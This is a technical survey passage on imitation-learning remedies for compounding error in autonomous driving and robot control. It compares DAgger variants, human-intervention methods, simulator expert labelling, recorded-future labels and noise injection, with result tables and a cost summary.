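To test DAgger without human labelling errors, Laskey and colleagues used a program as the expert in 100 random grid worlds. DAgger did better than learning from the expert's demonstrations alone when the policy was a linear one that couldn't represent the expert's behaviour. The two methods performed equally well with deep decision trees, which could represent it. Both still reached the expert's performance when each label had a 30% chance of being random, although they needed more data. Human errors may be harder to overcome because they can be systematic, and more data doesn't average those out.

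The study was a pilot with one task, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other robots. It also doesn't show that the clone's own states make poor training data, because the labels may have been the main problem. Collecting the labels differently could give better results.

### Letting the person take over

In HG-DAgger (Kelly et al., 2019), the expert decides when to take control and when to watch (*Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, 2021). RaC follows the same cycle of watching, taking over and retraining, but adds rules for each intervention.

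The labels are now ordinary demonstrations that start from the clone's own mistakes, and the expert can see the effect of every action. But the recordings leave out the moments before the takeover, when the clone made the mistake. If a driver takes over 1.5 seconds after a car begins to drift, the clone learns to return from the edge of the lane but not to avoid drifting there. A later method, Expert Intervention Learning, also uses the periods when the expert chose not to intervene.

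A supervisor spends far more time watching the robot than correcting it. If the robot needs help every five minutes and each intervention lasts ten seconds, an hour of supervision produces two minutes of corrections. Once the robot improves and needs help only every half hour, the same hour produces just 20 seconds. With noise injection, almost the whole hour would produce labelled data, though less of it would show the clone's particular mistakes.

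Safety also depends on the person's attention. A late takeover on a real road can cause a crash, and the policy can't learn how to prevent that crash from a label recorded after it became unavoidable.

### Checking the program that supplies the labels

In a simulator, a program that knows the position of every vehicle can label thousands of states, but its labels can be wrong. Zhong and colleagues examined PDM-Lite, a widely used expert program for CARLA, in states just before the policy had a collision. In about 30% of them, PDM-Lite's plan still led to a collision in a short simulation. PDM-Lite follows a fixed route and usually responds to danger by braking fully, which doesn't help if the car is too close to stop in time.

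RoG-DAgger checks the expert's plans before using them:

1. Run the policy in CARLA. After a collision or other infraction, let the expert take over, and save the two seconds before and after the takeover.
2. When braking along the route would not prevent a collision, try paths shifted to the side and, at junctions, other speeds. Simulate each plan and keep one that avoids the collision.
3. In a separate run, let the expert take over before the collision, close to the last moment at which the program can still find a safe plan. Save the following two seconds.
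4. Hide from the expert any road user that the policy's camera can't see. If a hidden road user was responsible for an infraction, discard the states before it.
5. Mix about 51,000 new samples with the original data at a ratio of 3 to 1, and continue training.

| Test | Measure | SimLingo | With RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | Driving score | 85.1 | 90.3 |
| Bench2Drive | Success rate | 67.3% | 73.5% |
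| Longest6 v2, with much longer routes | Driving score | 22 | 44 |
| Longest6 v2, with much longer routes | Route completion | 70% | 88% |
| Fail2Drive, ordinary situations | Success rate | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar situations | Success rate | 55.0% | 66.0% |

The main results have no confidence intervals. Bench2Drive has 220 routes, so with one unpaired run of each policy, the margin of error on the difference in success rate would be about 8.5 points, which is larger than the 6.2-point gain. The doubled score on the longer routes is stronger evidence, and it fits the idea that the training reduced compounding error.

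An expert that drives better doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy. PDM-Lite succeeds on 92% of Bench2Drive routes and the RoG-DAgger expert on only 82%, partly because it can't observe everything. Yet ordinary DAgger with PDM-Lite produced a policy with a success rate of 66.7%, about the same as SimLingo's. The two methods also differed in when the expert took over, so label quality may not explain the whole difference between their policies.

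Removing the labels from before the takeover also lowered the success rate, from 73.5% to 68.0%. If such a label specifies braking when the car should steer away, the policy learns a response that still ends in a crash. RoG-DAgger reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because its short simulations assume that other road users won't react to the car. It also depends on CARLA to create the states and their camera images.

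### Correcting the steering but not the braking

Lao Siji also uses a program as its teacher, but only for steering. Gao and colleagues started with openpilot, kept its image network unchanged, and trained about 5% of the parameters. The policy drove through reconstructed scenes in five rounds. In most rounds, a program used a map to label the states the policy reached with paths that returned to the lane within two to three seconds. The program gave no label if the car was more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off course, or if returning would require too sharp a turn.

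The original model scored 0.377. Training on human recordings raised this to 0.766, and the five rounds raised it to 0.907, averaged over three seeds. Of the 433 scenes, the number that scored zero fell from 247 to 91, and then to about 35. Removing the states with steering labels from the final training lowered the score by 0.117 (95% interval 0.089 to 0.145). The researchers had used these scenes to develop the method, so the score may be somewhat too high, but the submitted policy also came third in a challenge with a private test.

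The policy improved mainly in turns, where the number of scenes in which the car left its route fell from 21 to 3. Front collisions stayed at about 15 scenes. The policy had no labels for slowing down, and the recorded traffic couldn't react to the car. The system's main protection against front collisions was a separate rule that limits speed according to openpilot's estimate of the vehicle ahead. Without it, they rose to 76 scenes.

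Wrong speed labels may have contributed to the remaining collisions. When the policy lagged with nothing to yield to, its teacher supplied a faster speed as the label. The policy was ahead of the human driver in 31 of the 35 front collisions for which the researchers knew the human's timing. They didn't test removing the teacher's speed rule alone.

### Using the recorded future as the label

*Rectify, Don't Regret* (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026) takes its labels from the recording itself. The model predicts where a car will go over the next six seconds. During training, the car follows the first two seconds of the prediction, and the model predicts again from where the car ends up. The loss compares the new prediction with the rest of the recorded path, so the model learns to rejoin the path after drifting away.

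The training must treat the car's new position as fixed when it improves the second prediction. Otherwise, the model could reduce the loss by changing its first prediction to make the next position easier, instead of learning to recover. Models that Yadav and colleagues trained without this restriction had their fewest collisions at the replanning interval used in training.

On nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings, the benefit depended on how often the model made a new prediction. The table gives the percentage of predicted paths with a collision, as an average and standard deviation over five seeds.

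| Time between predictions | Training on recorded states only | Training on drifted states as well |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 2.97 ± 0.08 | 2.96 ± 0.10 |
| 2 seconds | 2.49 ± 0.14 | 2.38 ± 0.10 |
| 0.5 seconds | 3.95 ± 0.19 | 3.08 ± 0.22 |

The intermediate interval gave the best results, as it did with executed chunks. Training on drifted states reduced the harm from frequent predictions but did not remove it. At 0.5 seconds, this training also reduced the rate of leaving the road from 5.65% to 1.86%. At the same interval, the collision rate fell from 4.46% to 2.92% on a second dataset, DeepScenario, and from 2.84% to 2.35% on a third, Argoverse 2. These tests measure trajectory prediction with replayed traffic, not the performance of a complete driving system.

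A recorded path is the right target only while the situation still resembles the recording. If a car reaches a junction two seconds later than the human did, following the recorded path may put it in front of a vehicle that hadn't arrived when the human crossed. Drift has less time to build up over Yadav and colleagues' six-second horizon, and the corrections didn't make the motion less smooth. When Gao and colleagues used the human's path as the steering target, the score didn't change measurably, but at least three more scenes had an at-fault failure.

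RoaD (Garcia-Cobo et al., 2025) uses the policy's own rollouts as demonstrations. According to Yadav and colleagues, it guides the rollouts with the expert's recorded path, then fine-tunes the policy on them. The labels are therefore the policy's own actions, selected using the path the expert took next. If the guidance allows a poor manoeuvre, fine-tuning can reinforce it. The method also assumes that the rollouts stay close to the recorded path, so it is less suited to teaching recovery from large errors.

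### The case for one round of noisy data

Repeated correction may not be necessary. In Zhang and colleagues' HalfCheetah test, a single round of noisy demonstrations did about as well as five rounds of DAgger or DART.

Theorem 2, which guarantees this, requires smooth responses throughout and an expert that stabilises the system. In practice, the clone also needs enough noisy runs to fit the expert well on and around its usual path. Zhang and colleagues used trained networks as experts, which gave consistent labels in every state. They leave the extra benefit of repeated interaction to future work.

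Laskey and colleagues also used DART to help train a real robot to make a bed, using 50 demonstrations. When there were unfamiliar objects on the bed, the sheet covered 97% of the bed with DART and 63% with plain cloning. This is some evidence for noise injection over plain cloning, but the comparison didn't include on-policy correction.

In Lao Siji, neither kind of off-course data fully replaced the other. Removing the perturbed human recordings but keeping all the rollout data lowered the score by 0.063, while removing the rollout states with steering labels but keeping the perturbed recordings lowered it by 0.117. The perturbations were shifted and rotated views, not disturbances that a driver corrected, so this isn't a direct test of Zhang and colleagues' claim. The results do suggest that covering small offsets around every recording and correcting the policy's mistakes can both be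 useful.

### What each remedy costs

For a task that meets these conditions, one round of noisy demonstrations is a sensible first step. If rollouts still fail in states that the expert can recover from, the choice of on-policy method depends mainly on who or what can supply good labels. For driving, a program in a simulator is a good option because maps and vehicle positions are available. For a robot handling cloth or food, a person who takes over control may be the only reliable expert.

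| Remedy | Expert time | Simulator | Danger during collection | Failures that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted or redrawn driving scenes | None beyond the original recordings | Not always, but needs a way to create new views | None | Offsets outside the chosen range, misleading images, reactions of other drivers |
| Staged recovery demonstrations | One extra session | No | Low if the staged states are safe | Failures that nobody anticipated |
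| Noise injection | Similar to ordinary demonstrations, but more tiring | No | Moderate on real machines | Large errors, abrupt changes, states with no recovery |
| Regularisation and weight averaging | None | No | None | Smooth responses in the wrong direction |
| Action chunks | None | No | None, but reactions are slower in use | Unstable systems and sudden events |
| Past observations | None | No | None | Copycat behaviour, especially with little data |
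| DAgger with human labels | High, with many labels and several rounds | No | High if a poor policy runs on a real machine | Inconsistent labels |
| Human interventions | High, because someone must watch every run | No | Moderate to high, depending on how fast the person reacts | Late takeovers and rare failures |
| Program labels on the policy's own states | Little once the program exists | Usually | None in simulation | Wrong or missing labels, and differences between simulation and reality |
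| Recorded future as the label | None beyond the original recordings | A simple replay may be enough | None | Drift so large that the recording no longer fits |
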